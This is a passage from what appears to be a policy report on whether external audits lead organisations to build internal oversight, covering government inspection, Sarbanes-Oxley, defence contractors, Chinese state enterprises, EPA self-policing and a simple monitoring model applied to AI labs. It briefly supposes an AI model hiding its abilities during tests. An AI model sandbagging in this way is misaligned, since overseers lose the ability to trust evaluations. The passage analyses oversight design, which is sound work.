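Another possible cause of the growth is a bargain that Hood and Scott describe between politicians and public managers. Managers got more freedom over matters such as hiring, pay and contracts, and in return had to publish more about their results and submit to more inspection. On this account, inspectors multiplied because politicians had given up direct control, not because one inspector created a need for the next. The bargain didn't always hold, and some managers ended up with both more detailed rules and more inspectors, which Hood and Scott call a "double whammy".

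The count of formal overseers leaves out other kinds of checking. *Regulation inside government* (1999), a book based on a two-year study of British government, compares formal oversight with control through competition, unpredictability and what it calls mutuality, or pressure from peers. Police officers who patrol in pairs, for example, are under mutual control. Hood and Scott say that senior British civil servants traditionally kept one another in line through shared and mostly unwritten rules, and that reform shifted the emphasis towards formal oversight and competition. If so, some of the new formal checking replaced informal checking that already took place inside departments. The same could happen in a lab if researchers who are used to challenging one another's results start to leave that to a compliance team.

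How the inspected bodies responded matters most here, but Hood and Scott list it among the open questions. They ask whether public bodies create "buffer units" to deal with regulators, and which internal units become the regulators' allies or resist them. They also say little was known about compliance costs, meaning the costs of supplying information, arranging visits and rehearsing answers. Counting the people who did this work would have been a good start on testing whether audit induces oversight.

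In 1999 the British government's White Paper *Modernising Government* embraced "enforced self-regulation", a form of induced oversight. The regulator lets an organisation write its own rules and steps in only if the organisation fails, with increasingly severe sanctions, so an organisation that wants to be left alone has a strong reason to police itself. Hood and Scott explain that this works only if the political culture lets both the organisation and the regulator use a lot of discretion, and if lobbying can't stop the sanctions from escalating. Their earlier research had found that Britain met neither condition. *Regulation of government* (2000) judged the White Paper's actual measures limited and half-hearted, so the episode is poor evidence about how well the idea would work if a government seriously tried it.

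### Audits assigned by chance

None of these cases includes a comparison between audited agencies and similar ones that were not audited. Economists have come closer. Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in Indonesia in which some villages learned, before they built a road with public money, that the government would certainly audit the project. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and by that measure less money went missing in those villages than in the others. In Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities for audit by lottery, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found less corruption in municipalities that had already been audited.

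These results are good evidence that government audit can change behaviour, but the researchers measured missing money and corruption, not changes in staffing. A village leader who expects an audit can steal less without hiring anyone.

Audit can also push people towards whatever the auditor checks least. Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz studied public purchasing in Chile, where an auction has to follow more rules than a direct purchase from a chosen supplier. Auditors who looked for broken rules therefore found more problems with auctions. After an audit, public bodies used fewer auctions and more direct purchases, although auctions are the more open method. They didn't need an internal monitor to make this change, but a clever one could have recommended it. Likewise, a lab that faced strict audits of its public releases might keep more of its most capable models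 for internal use, perhaps at its compliance team's suggestion.

A lottery like Brazil's could test the claim about monitors quite well. Researchers would count the people who check their colleagues' work in each municipality before the draw and again a few years later, then compare the audited municipalities with the rest. They would also need to check what the new monitors had found, because otherwise a town hall that hired people only to keep its receipts in order would count as a success.

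## Audits that test a company's own controls

When the GAO stopped examining every federal payment and began reviewing agencies' financial controls, it adopted a method that auditors of large companies also use. Auditors who can't check everything test the company's own controls, so the company needs controls they can test. This is the most direct way for an outside audit to add to internal oversight. It doesn't require leaders to be frightened or a clerk to gradually become a monitor.

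### How a controls audit works

Suppose a company pays a million invoices a year. An auditor could check whether the payments are genuine by comparing a few thousand of them with orders and deliveries. Or she could do a controls audit, in which she finds out how the company prevents false payments and tests whether its method works.

The company first writes down what could go wrong, such as an employee paying an invented supplier, and the controls that should prevent it. It might have one employee approve new suppliers and another approve payments, and require a second signature on any payment above $10,000. The company's own staff then test the controls, for example by pulling a batch of payments above $10,000 and checking for the second signature. Managers use the results to decide whether the controls work, and sign a statement of their conclusion.

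The auditor then follows an invoice from arrival to payment to see whether the process matches the documents. She chooses her own sample and repeats the tests. If some signatures are missing, she asks whether another control would have caught a false payment, and how large that payment could have been. American auditors call a fault a "material weakness" if it leaves a reasonable possibility of an undetected significant error in the accounts. If she finds even one, she must issue an adverse opinion, a formal conclusion that the controls are not effective. The company then repairs the control and runs it long enough to produce fresh evidence, and the auditor tests it again.

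If employees skip the required second signature on 5 per cent of large payments, a random sample of n payments has a 0.95ⁿ chance of showing no fault, which is about 28 per cent for 25 payments and under 5 per cent for 60. An auditor can therefore learn a lot from a small sample when a control operates many thousands of times. Some controls at an AI lab operate this often, such as an automatic check on what its AI agents may do, but others operate rarely. If a risk team approved six model releases last year, the auditor can examine all six and still not know how the team would behave if the seventh were late and a competitor had just released a better model.

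The method also requires every control to leave a record. A manager who reads each invoice carefully but signs nothing will fail the test, while one who signs without reading may pass. A good auditor will ask the second manager what he looked at, but his answers are only limited evidence of whether he read the invoices.

### Why auditors moved from results to systems

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gives the best-known account of this change in *The Audit Society* (1997). As LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance* summarises his argument, auditing expanded in Britain because the government moved from direct to indirect methods of governing. It delegated work to regulatory bodies and relied on organisations to control themselves. A ministry that no longer runs a service can't check it by looking at what its own staff are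 doing, so it wants assurance that whoever runs the service has a system for catching mistakes.

Downs's laws predict more overseers, but all of them could be outside the organisation they watch. Power argues that some of this growth must happen inside the organisation, because an outside auditor has nothing to examine until the organisation builds a control system. Maijoor, discussing research on internal control in light of Power's book, called the rise of internal control systems the most important development to accompany the growth of auditing.

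Power didn't think this was necessarily an improvement. Organisations changed themselves to become auditable, mainly by creating numerical measures of performance that an auditor could inspect. Value-for-money audits, for instance, were supposed to examine whether public policies worked, but in practice tended to examine measurable outputs and costs. After the 2008 financial crisis, he similarly complained that risk management in firms had given more attention to risks that were easy to audit than to difficult ones, and that systems that treated each firm separately had missed the risks that arise from connections between firms. A lab could likewise have excellent records of who had completed security training and much poorer ones of whether its tests could detect a model hiding its abilities.

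LSE wrote its summary to show the influence of its research, so the summary is better evidence of what Power argued than of whether he was right. Maijoor found that researchers used "internal control" to mean very different things at different levels of an organisation, and that the separate lines of research had little influence on one another. Many claims that control systems help companies run well therefore still needed testing.

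### Defence contractors

American defence contractors have some of the longest experience of government auditors of any private companies. The Defense Contract Audit Agency has audited them since 1965, because the Pentagon often can't agree a price in advance for something nobody has built. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the Pentagon pays the company's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top. The company's accounting system then largely determines the bill, so the government has an interest in whether that system works.

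A standard contract clause, *Contractor Business Systems* (2025), covers six systems: accounting, estimating, purchasing, property management, materials management, and earned value management, which compares a project's progress with its budget and schedule. The audit agency generally examines the accounting, estimating and materials systems, and the Defense Contract Management Agency reviews the other three. Both agencies send their findings to a contracting officer, who manages the contract and decides whether a system has a material weakness. The definition of a material weakness is almost the same as in company audits.

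After an initial finding, the contractor has 30 days to respond in writing. If the officer isn't persuaded, he withholds 5 per cent of interim payments, or up to 10 per cent if several systems are faulty. The contractor then has 45 days to repair the fault or submit an acceptable plan. The rate falls to 2 per cent once the contractor is carrying out the plan effectively, and goes back up if the contractor stops following it. If the officer hasn't made a decision within 90 days of hearing that the repairs are complete, he must cut the withholding by at least half.

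The contractor gets the withheld money back after it repairs the system, so the penalty is the delay. For a company that bills $100 million a month, withholding 5 per cent would delay $60 million over a year. If the company borrowed to cover the gap at 8 per cent interest, it would pay roughly $2.6 million in interest that year. It might well hire a few people to avoid that, but only to meet the terms of a contract. The companion clause on accounting systems lists management reviews or internal audits among its requirements for an acceptable system. Most of the checking this regime produces is therefore ordered oversight.

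The contractors' ethics programmes look more like a choice. In the mid-1980s, after scandals over false billing and overpriced spare parts, a presidential commission led by the industrialist David Packard urged contractors to govern themselves better. In 1986 a group of large contractors formed the Defense Industry Initiative. They promised to write codes of ethics, train employees in them, let employees report wrongdoing without retaliation, monitor their own compliance, and disclose violations to the government. No general procurement rule required this at the time.

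The auditors probably deserve little of the credit. Contractors had faced the audit agency for two decades without forming anything like the Initiative. But by 1986, prosecutors were bringing cases, newspapers were reporting on overpriced toilet seats, and Congress was considering tougher laws. Audits may have contributed by uncovering some of the overcharging, but a company that adopts an ethics code because it fears prosecution might have done the same if journalists had found the problem.

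The voluntary programmes later became compulsory for many contractors. By the end of 2008, federal procurement rules required most large contractors, except those selling commercial items, to have a code of conduct, an internal control system with its own monitoring and auditing, and a channel such as a hotline for reporting misconduct. The number of hotlines at defence companies today is therefore very weak evidence of what those companies would have built voluntarily.

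Government audits of companies' controls have also sometimes been poor. In 2009 the GAO reported widespread quality problems at the Defense Contract Audit Agency, including audits of contractors' internal controls in which the auditors had done too little testing to support their opinions. A contractor could have passed such an audit with controls that were well documented but didn't work in practice.

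### Listed companies and the exempt small firms

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at companies including Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) orders oversight within a listed company by requiring its managers to assess its controls over financial reporting and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) mandates a private audit by requiring the company's outside auditor to report on those controls too.

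In 2010 Congress exempted small companies from the auditor's report, as GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) explains. The exemption covers companies with a public float below $75 million, meaning the market value of the shares held by outside investors. These companies must still assess their own controls, as larger ones do, but no auditor has to check the result. If the outside audit adds nothing to the self-assessment requirement, the two groups should be about equally honest in their self-assessments.

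Exempting firms from audits of their internal controls seems to have cost more than it saved. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated the savings by comparing the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt firms from 2003 to 2014, according to freewritings.law's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (2018). Exempt firms saved $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014. But firms that misreported their controls and failed to repair them had operating results that were $719 million worse in total. The failure to disclose weak controls also delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

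The $935 million shouldn't simply be added to the $719 million, because the shares eventually fell, and until then investors who sold at the inflated price gained what the buyers lost. But the lost operating performance alone is nearly twice the saving in fees. Exempt firms in general saved on fees, including the honest ones, while the losses came from the firms that misreported.

These totals are uncertain because any estimate has to infer how common unreported weaknesses were. A badly run firm may also have both poor controls and poor results without the first causing the second, and exempt firms are by definition smaller than audited ones. Still, the comparison suggests that outside audits of controls complement internal oversight. Managers who know that an auditor will repeat their tests appear more likely to admit that a control is broken and then fix it.

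That effect goes beyond the order, but it concerns how honestly companies assess their own controls and the repairs that follow. It doesn't show that audited firms employ more monitors. GAO found that compliance costs include staff and technology as well as auditors' fees, but that the internal costs are hard to separate from broader spending, such as software a company also uses for other purposes. Auditors don't usually itemise their fees for section 404(b) work either. Larger, non-exempt companies generally spent more on complying with the Act as a whole, but part of that went to their auditors.

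The cost of compliance may also fall as companies gain experience. Research by Iliev, cited in CLS Blue Sky Blog, found substantial costs when companies first complied with section 404(b). According to the blog, the rule's supporters argued that costs would drop once companies moved from building controls to maintaining them. If the supporters are right, some of the early growth in staff may have been temporary, and a researcher who counted monitors only in the first two years would overestimate the lasting effect.

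### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created an overseer for the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors review a selection of each audit firm's work and report what the firm did badly. Managers now check the controls, auditors check the managers, and the PCAOB checks the auditors, much as Downs would have predicted.

The board's first standard for controls audits led to duplicated work and very high fees, and in 2007 the board replaced it with one that let auditors concentrate on the greatest risks and do less work at simpler companies. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) report that adverse opinions on controls became rarer between 2005 and 2009. This might be because companies repaired their controls or because auditors looked less hard. Rice and Weber found that only 32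 per cent of companies that later had to correct their accounts had disclosed a related material weakness during the period of the error, which is one reason to suspect the auditors.

From 2010 the board told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. To test whether this worked, DeFond and Lennox used reports on controls for the fiscal years 2010 to 2013. For each audit firm they calculated a deficiency rate:

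deficiency rate = inspected audits with a fault in the controls work ÷ all inspected audits

If inspectors looked at 20 of a firm's audits and found such a fault in five, the rate would be 25 per cent. The researchers then asked whether firms with higher rates went on to issue more adverse opinions. They couldn't compare inspected American auditors with uninspected ones, because the board inspects every firm that audits listed companies. So they compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

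Auditors responded to criticism. As the deficiency rate rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, a client's predicted chance of receiving an adverse opinion rises from 2.0 to 5.2 per cent.

Several findings suggest that the criticised auditors had not merely become more cautious and begun failing clients whose controls were fine. After a critical report, auditors were more likely to issue adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained material errors. Audit fees also rose, which fits with auditors doing more work, although the rise was statistically significant only for the larger audit firms that the board inspects every year. Firms did not get better inspection reports after issuing more adverse opinions, because inspectors judged how well a firm had tested the controls and didn't second-guess the opinion itself. They found that the auditor had tested controls inadequately in 17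 per cent of inspected audits and had not properly assessed how serious a known weakness was in 2 per cent.

The inspectors don't choose audits at random, so a firm's deficiency rate may not represent its work as a whole. A bad inspection also hurts auditors' pay and chances of promotion, so an overseer with less influence over their careers might get a smaller response.

For a lab, the result is mainly evidence about what happens after a law requires a private audit. An auditor whom the company pays may test its controls too lightly, and an inspector can correct some of this by reviewing the auditor's work. The study is much weaker evidence about whether the company expands its own oversight. A client that receives an adverse opinion has a good reason to repair the control, but it could do so by changing some software, without expanding oversight.

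Audit firms also have internal monitors who inspect their audit teams' work. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams could often predict which audits the monitors would choose, and put more effort into those. The extra effort made a good rating more likely, and there was some evidence that the client's accounts improved too. Teams returned to their old level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on that client's later audits after a bad one. This harder work improved the accounts if the PCAOB had not judged the firm's internal inspection programme deficient.

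That last result suggests that an outsider who examines an internal monitor can tell, at least roughly, how well it works, but it doesn't show that the outsider improved it. The drop in effort after a favourable rating should also worry anyone designing internal reviews at a lab, because a team that knows which of its models the reviewers will examine can take less care with the others.

### Chinese state enterprises

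China's National Audit Office audits state-owned companies. Asian Legal Business reported that the office had published its 2012 audits of several large groups, including the oil company China National Petroleum, the conglomerate China Resources and the weapons maker China South Industries. The central government directly controlled 113 such groups at the time.

Because the office publishes findings on some groups and not others, researchers can compare them. A common method takes listed companies that belong to the state groups and gives each a score for internal control. The estimated effect of an audit is then

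(score after − score before) for audited companies − (score after − score before) for the rest.

In an invented example, if audited companies' scores rose from 650 to 690 and other companies' scores rose from 650 to 675, the estimated effect of the audit would be 40 minus 25, or 15 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised every company's score equally, such as a new accounting rule. Chinese researchers have generally reported that internal control improves after a government audit.

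The improvement may not mean that companies added monitors. One widely used score, from the Chinese firm DIB, depends largely on how well a company achieves the goals of internal control, such as lawful conduct, reliable accounts and good business results. A company could gain points by breaking fewer rules or having a better year, even if it hired no one to monitor its work.

Companies were also required to improve their internal controls. In 2008 the finance ministry and four other bodies, including the National Audit Office, which also conducted audits, issued a basic standard for these controls. From 2012 state-controlled companies on the main stock exchanges had to publish an evaluation of their controls and an auditor's opinion on them. An audited company whose score rose may simply have started to follow the standard sooner than the others.

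The office does not choose whom to audit by lottery, as Brazil did with its municipalities. If it picks groups in a bad year, their scores will probably recover somewhat even without an audit. The heads of these enterprises also owe their jobs to the party and the state, so a bad audit can end their careers in a way that the founder of a private lab needn't fear.

Some of the Chinese research measures something further still from internal oversight. Yang (2016), in *Government audit and earnings quality of Chinese State-Owned Enterprises*, used data from more than 1,000 firms and compared audited state enterprises with their own earlier performance, with state enterprises that the office had not audited, and with other manufacturers. The measure was discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash and that a firm's growth and equipment don't explain. In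 the standard version of the model,

accruals = a + b × (change in revenue) + c × (plant and equipment) + e,

with everything scaled by the size of the firm, and e is the discretionary part. A large e suggests that managers have been adjusting the profits. If it shrinks after an audit, managers have probably become more honest, but they may have managed that without any help from an internal auditor.

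The office also protects the state's financial interests as an owner, which have little to do with a company's controls. In its report on the 2024 budget, it found that state enterprises were not turning over enough of their profits to the central government, according to Trivium China's *National Audit Office flags shortfall in SOE profit remittances* (2025).

### What companies keep when the order ends

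Nearly all the internal oversight in these three groups of companies exists because of an order, and none of these studies counts the monitors companies hired beyond those required. One way to identify them would be to end the order and see which monitors the companies keep. The United States has started to do something like this with its defence contractors.

The 2026 defence authorisation law exempts "nontraditional" contractors from the business-system rules, the federal principles on allowable costs and the duty to supply certified cost data. The exemption was in force by February, according to Forvis Mazars' *2026 NDAA Potentially Historic Changes for NDCs* (2026). A nontraditional contractor is roughly one that has not worked under the full Cost Accounting Standards in the past year, so a lab that sells the Pentagon access to its models would probably qualify.

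PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, citing Federal News Network, reports that the NDAA change could affect more than 90 per cent of the defence industry. That figure probably overstates the change for business systems, because the clause on withholding payments only ever applied to contracts under the Cost Accounting Standards, and many of these companies had no such contracts.

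A change to the thresholds for those standards would make a better test. Cherry Bekaert, an accounting firm, reports that the standards now apply from $35 million, up from $2.5 million, and in full from $100 million, up from $50 million. Researchers could count the internal auditors at companies that are no longer covered and at similar companies that still are. But companies that lose coverage are freed from the order and much of the government audit at the same time, so if they dismissed their internal auditors, researchers would find it hard to tell which of the two had kept those auditors employed.

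A Pentagon memo of 14 September 2026 may help to separate the effect of requiring internal controls from the effect of the threat of government review. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026) explains that a discretionary review of a contractor's business systems now requires a written finding of specific, material risk, so officials can no longer start one routinely. The memo doesn't amend the procurement regulations, so a large contractor still under the Cost Accounting Standards must still keep acceptable systems but can expect fewer government reviews of them. If such companies cut their internal checking over the next few years, the threat of review was probably making them do more of it than the requirement alone would have.

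Several things will complicate the test. The memo also directs the department to accept a certificate from an independent accounting firm in place of its own review, so private auditors may replace some of the government ones. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards* reports that audits of the costs contractors claim under cost-reimbursement contracts will continue. Someone would also have to count the internal auditors soon, before the companies have time to adjust.

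## When an audited firm gains or loses by watching itself

A company that no longer has to employ internal auditors will probably keep some if it gains by finding its own faults. An outside audit can increase that gain, because the company may now pay a penalty for a fault it misses. But it can also reduce the gain, because the auditor may find the fault for free or use the company's own records against it. External audit complements a company's monitoring if it leads the company to monitor more, and substitutes for it if it leads the company to monitor less.

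### A model with a single fault

A small model, which is this report's own illustration and doesn't come from the literature, shows what the result depends on.

Suppose a product has a serious fault with probability p. The firm chooses m, its chance of catching the fault if there is one. Monitoring costs cm²/2, so raising m gets more expensive as m grows. If the firm misses the fault, a government auditor finds it with probability a, and the firm pays F, which covers any fine, the bad publicity and the repairs. If the auditor misses it too, the firm bears its own loss L, such as lost business from customers who leave after an accident. A firm that catches the fault fixes it, which leaves a record. The auditor reads that record with probability a, and this costs the firm R.

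The firm's expected cost is therefore

cm²/2 + p(1 − m)[aF + (1 − a)L] + pmaR.

This is lowest when a little more monitoring would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

m = p[aF + (1 − a)L − aR]/c.

Rearranging the same expression gives m = p[L + a(F − L − R)]/c. More audit (a larger a) therefore raises monitoring only if F is greater than L + R, meaning that the firm loses more from being caught by the auditor than from the undetected fault and the incriminating record combined.

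In this example, p = 0.2, c = 10 and L = 20, with money in millions of dollars. The last column gives the chance that a fault exists and neither the firm nor the auditor finds it.

| Case | a | F | R | Monitoring m | Fault escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | – | – | 0.40 | 12% |
| High penalty, harmless records | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0.70 | 3% |
| Low penalty, harmless records | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 7.5% |
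| High penalty, costly records | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 0.30 | 7% |

Without an audit, the firm catches 40 per cent of faults because it wants to avoid losing $20 million. When an auditor finds half of the faults the firm misses and each discovery costs the firm $50 million, the firm has much more to lose and catches 70 per cent.

With a penalty of $5 million, a firm that has missed a fault is better off if the auditor catches it, because the auditor saves it from a $20 million loss. The firm therefore leaves some of the searching to the auditor. Pre-release tests by the British and American AI institutes may have this effect, because a lab gets some free testing if an institute finds a flaw in private and the lab fixes it before launch.

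When the penalty is high but the records are costly, the firm still fears the auditor but also worries about its own records. A fault it catches now costs it $20 million on average (half of $40 million), as much as an undetected accident, so it monitors less than it would if nobody audited it.

Audit lowered the firm's monitoring in two of these cases, but fewer faults escaped in all of them, because the auditor caught more faults than the firm stopped catching. An audit can therefore be worth having even if it fails to produce internal oversight. Audit lets more faults escape only if records are very costly to the firm. If R were 80 and the auditor found only a fifth of missed faults, monitoring would fall to 0.20 and the chance of an escaped fault would rise from 12 to 12.8 per cent. A record might cost this much if the law punished a firm far more harshly for a fault it knew about than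 for one it had overlooked.

The model omits the revenue a firm loses when monitoring delays a product, which may be the largest cost at a lab racing a competitor. Suppose each fault the firm catches delays a release and costs it D, which is then subtracted from the terms inside the brackets. If D is 20, the firm does no monitoring without an audit, and the audit with a high penalty and harmless records raises m only to 0.30. Audit still helps only if F exceeds L + R, because the delay costs the same whether or not anyone audits the firm. But if D is 30, the firm does no monitoring unless the auditor finds more than a third of missed faults, so a light audit of a lab in a hurry might have no effect on its monitoring.

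The model also leaves out harm to other people, so m can be far too low for society even after an audit has raised it. It assumes that a firm fixes whatever it catches, which is optimistic given what OpenAI's staff reportedly experienced before the Hugging Face hack. The variable m represents the result of monitoring rather than the number of monitors.

### Fines for what a company finds itself

Legal scholars have studied something close to R for three decades. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) gave the problem its name. American companies have traditionally been strictly liable for their employees' crimes, however hard they tried to prevent them. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) explains that, under this rule, monitoring lowers what a company expects to pay by deterring some crimes, but raises it by helping the government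 discover and prove those that still occur.

In their example, five employees of an unmonitored firm break the law, and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore won't monitor, and raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

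Monitoring can save the firm money if it deters more people, but the firm will still do too little of it. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of offenders from five to two and raises the probability of detecting each one from one-fifth to one-third. It prevents three of the five offences, but the firm's expected penalty falls only from one fine to two-thirds of a fine.

The single-fault model gives a similar result if the firm pays the same fine whether or not it caught the fault itself. R then equals F, the two terms cancel, and m = p(1 − a)L/c. With a = 0.5, monitoring is 0.20, half its level without an audit, whatever the size of the fine, so an official could not increase monitoring by raising the fine.

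The problem may be worse for AI labs than for the companies Arlen had in mind. Monitoring can deter an employee from taking a bribe, so a company that risks creating evidence against itself gets fewer offences in return. But a model that hides some of its abilities during tests won't necessarily do so less often because the lab has hired people to look for it. If monitoring doesn't make such faults rarer, the lab gains only the chance to fix them, and the fear of creating evidence is more likely to discourage it from monitoring.

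Strict liability works well for measures that make an offence harder to commit without making it easier to detect. Arlen and Kraakman give examples such as tighter security at a drug warehouse, and pay that doesn't depend on short-run profits. The company knows best which of these will work, and a fine equal to the expected harm gives it a reason to choose well. A lab that feared a large penalty might therefore become considerably safer without hiring more monitors, by securing its model weights better and ending bonuses for early releases.

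### Credit for looking and reporting

The obvious solution is to treat a firm more leniently if it monitored itself properly. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, a firm that monitors well is exempt from the fine, which is twice what good monitoring costs. A firm that doesn't monitor expects to pay one fine, so monitoring well halves its expected costs.

A company that escapes all liability by monitoring has no reason to care about the harm that monitoring fails to prevent, and may sell too much of a dangerous product. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a high default penalty that is reduced, but not to zero, if the company monitors, investigates and reports what it finds.

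The gap between the two penalties has to be large, because reporting turns a possible penalty into a certain one. If a company keeps quiet, the government might discover the offence anyway with probability g. The company will report only if

reduced penalty ≤ g × full penalty.

If a company that confesses pays a reduced penalty of $10 million, and one that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the full penalty has to be at least $40 million to make confessing worthwhile. If the chance is one in twenty, it has to be at least $200 million. A government that can't find much by itself therefore can't expect companies to confess much unless its penalties are enormous. Internal reporting thus depends on external audit, which comparing "inside" and "outside" monitors can obscure.

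The sentencing guidelines that American courts have applied to companies since 1991 roughly follow this pattern. In 1997, a company that neglected its duties could face two to four times a base fine, while some companies with full credit might pay only 5 to 20 per cent of it. Arlen and Kraakman approved of the approach but thought the details defeated much of its purpose. A company received credit for its monitoring only if it also reported the offence, so a board that doubted whether its managers would report had less reason to pay for monitoring. They proposed that, in most circumstances, a company should get partial credit for monitoring even if it didn't report.

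Leniency of this kind also makes monitoring believable to employees. Arlen and Kraakman describe a brokerage firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. The brokers can't tell whether anyone listens to the tapes, and may suspect that the firm doesn't bother. If the firm would lose a large reduction in its penalty by not listening, the brokers have reason to think somebody does. Researchers at a lab may likewise doubt that anyone reads the logs of how they use an unreleased model.

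Someone also has to decide what counts as proper monitoring. If courts set the standard too low, companies monitor too little, and if the standard is vague, the promise of leniency is worth less. Arlen and Kraakman expect particular trouble where an industry has no standard way of monitoring, which fairly describes frontier AI. Even so, they think a badly specified duty is usually better than strict liability alone, because it will lead to some monitoring where strict liability might lead to none.

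### Internal auditors who side with the manager

So far the firm has made its decisions as if it were one person. But a manager may want to hide a fault that the shareholders would want to know about, and may be able to persuade the internal auditor to help.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, analyse a firm whose shareholders use auditors' reports to decide how to reward a manager who knows more than they do. In the model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude. Kofman and Lawarree show that the best contract may include random external audits, and that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

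Harsher punishment, though, makes collusion more expensive for shareholders to prevent, because a manager with more to lose can offer the auditor a larger bribe. In a lab, a head of research could bribe the internal auditor without money, by using influence over the auditor's budget or next promotion. A government that threatened lab executives with very large personal penalties would therefore also need to protect the people who report on them.

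External and internal auditors may work better together if the external audits are random. An occasional visit is much cheaper than a permanent outside team, and an internal auditor who has kept quiet about something can't be sure the visitor won't find it. But the result depends on external auditors not colluding. That is easier to believe of an official than of an auditor the company pays, although officials may hope for jobs in the industry.

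External auditors may also know less than insiders. Arlen and Kraakman expect insiders to investigate more effectively in many cases because companies withhold information from outsiders. But a well-informed insider who reports little of what they know is of limited use alone, as is an honest outsider who sees little. This is perhaps the best argument for having an outsider check the insider's work.

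### Self-policing under American pollution law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies credit for finding their own violations since January 1996. *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets out the revised terms. EPA divides a civil penalty into the money that the company saved by breaking the law and a punitive part, and drops the punitive part if the company meets nine conditions. Among other things, the company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, disclose it within 21 days, and normally correct it within 60. It must also find and disclose the violation before the government or anyone else was likely to reveal it. If the company found the violation some other way but meets the other eight conditions, EPA cuts the punitive part by 75 per cent. EPA will also generally not recommend prosecuting a company that discloses in good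 faith, although it may still recommend prosecuting individuals.

Under the policy, a company gets no credit for a violation it found through monitoring that a law, permit or court order required. If a factory has to run a smoke sensor and the sensor detects an illegal emission, the policy doesn't apply. This condition makes the policy especially relevant to induced oversight, because it rewards companies for monitoring they weren't required to do.

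Invented figures show how this could change a company's decision. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of $50 million, of which $10 million is the money saved, and take the other values from the case with costly records. A company that finds the violation and stays silent has a one-half chance of losing $40 million, so silence costs it $20 million on average, while disclosure always costs $10 million. With the credit available, monitoring rises from 0.30 to 0.50, above the 0.40 the company would choose without any audit. But if inspectors found only a tenth of such violations, silence would cost $4 million on average, so the company would not disclose.

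By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Some of these organisations would have found the same violations without the policy.

A 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, cited by EPA, bears more directly on whether inspection makes companies look for their own violations. Of the companies that conducted environmental audits, more than 90 per cent said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. This is some of the most direct evidence of induced oversight from any industry, because the companies described the motive themselves. But respondents could give several reasons, so the survey doesn't show how many audits would have stopped without inspectors. More than half also said they would expand their auditing in exchange for lower penalties, but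 they had an incentive to say so while the government was deciding whether to lower them.

The violations that companies disclosed were mostly small. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared them with violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were more likely to involve reporting failures and less likely to involve emissions. Companies may have been hiding the serious violations, fixing them quietly, or not looking for them. The terms of the policy could also explain part of the difference, because EPA can still collect whatever a company saved by breaking the law. That is probably little for a late form and a lot for a filter the company never bought.

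Studies disagree on whether inspections prompt disclosure. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that didn't use the disclosure policy but were caught breaking environmental law in the same period. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, and suggested that agencies can do relatively little to encourage it. The comparison group weakens this conclusion, because the companies in it had also faced government scrutiny. If inspections encouraged disclosure, this comparison could easily miss it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached the opposite conclusion, finding that regulators had to devote substantial enforcement resources to get companies to take part. Their result is also what we would expect if companies weigh what they gain and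 lose by reporting.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted their enforcement towards other companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the disclosing companies had deserved the lighter enforcement.

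An earlier version of the study, from 2008, found that facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But when Toffel and Short separated the facilities by their past record, they found strong evidence of improvement among those with clean records and none among those with worse ones. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, since there was evidence of reduced scrutiny only for the clean facilities.

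These studies can't fully separate the effect of self-policing from differences in the companies that volunteer for it. A well-run factory might disclose an old violation and pollute less the next year, both because it had hired a new environmental manager. Still, the split by past record is evidence against the idea that a promise of self-policing can reform a careless company. A lab with a run of serious incidents would resemble the facilities that showed no improvement, and an auditor would have little reason to accept its promise in place of an inspection.

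Inspecting good performers less often can also weaken their self-monitoring. In the model with a high penalty and harmless records, cutting the auditor's chance of finding a missed fault from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the firm's monitoring from 0.70 to 0.46. The prospect of fewer inspections may encourage a company to build a good monitoring system, but once inspections drop off, the company has less reason to pay for it. Toffel and Short's disclosing facilities did improve, so this effect was evidently too small to cancel the gains there.

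EPA was still offering the policy in January 2021 and had by then added separate terms for new owners of a facility. A company that has just bought a factory may be the ideal candidate for self-policing. It has unusually little to fear from the factory's records, because a previous owner was responsible for the violations in them.

### Keeping internal findings from the auditor

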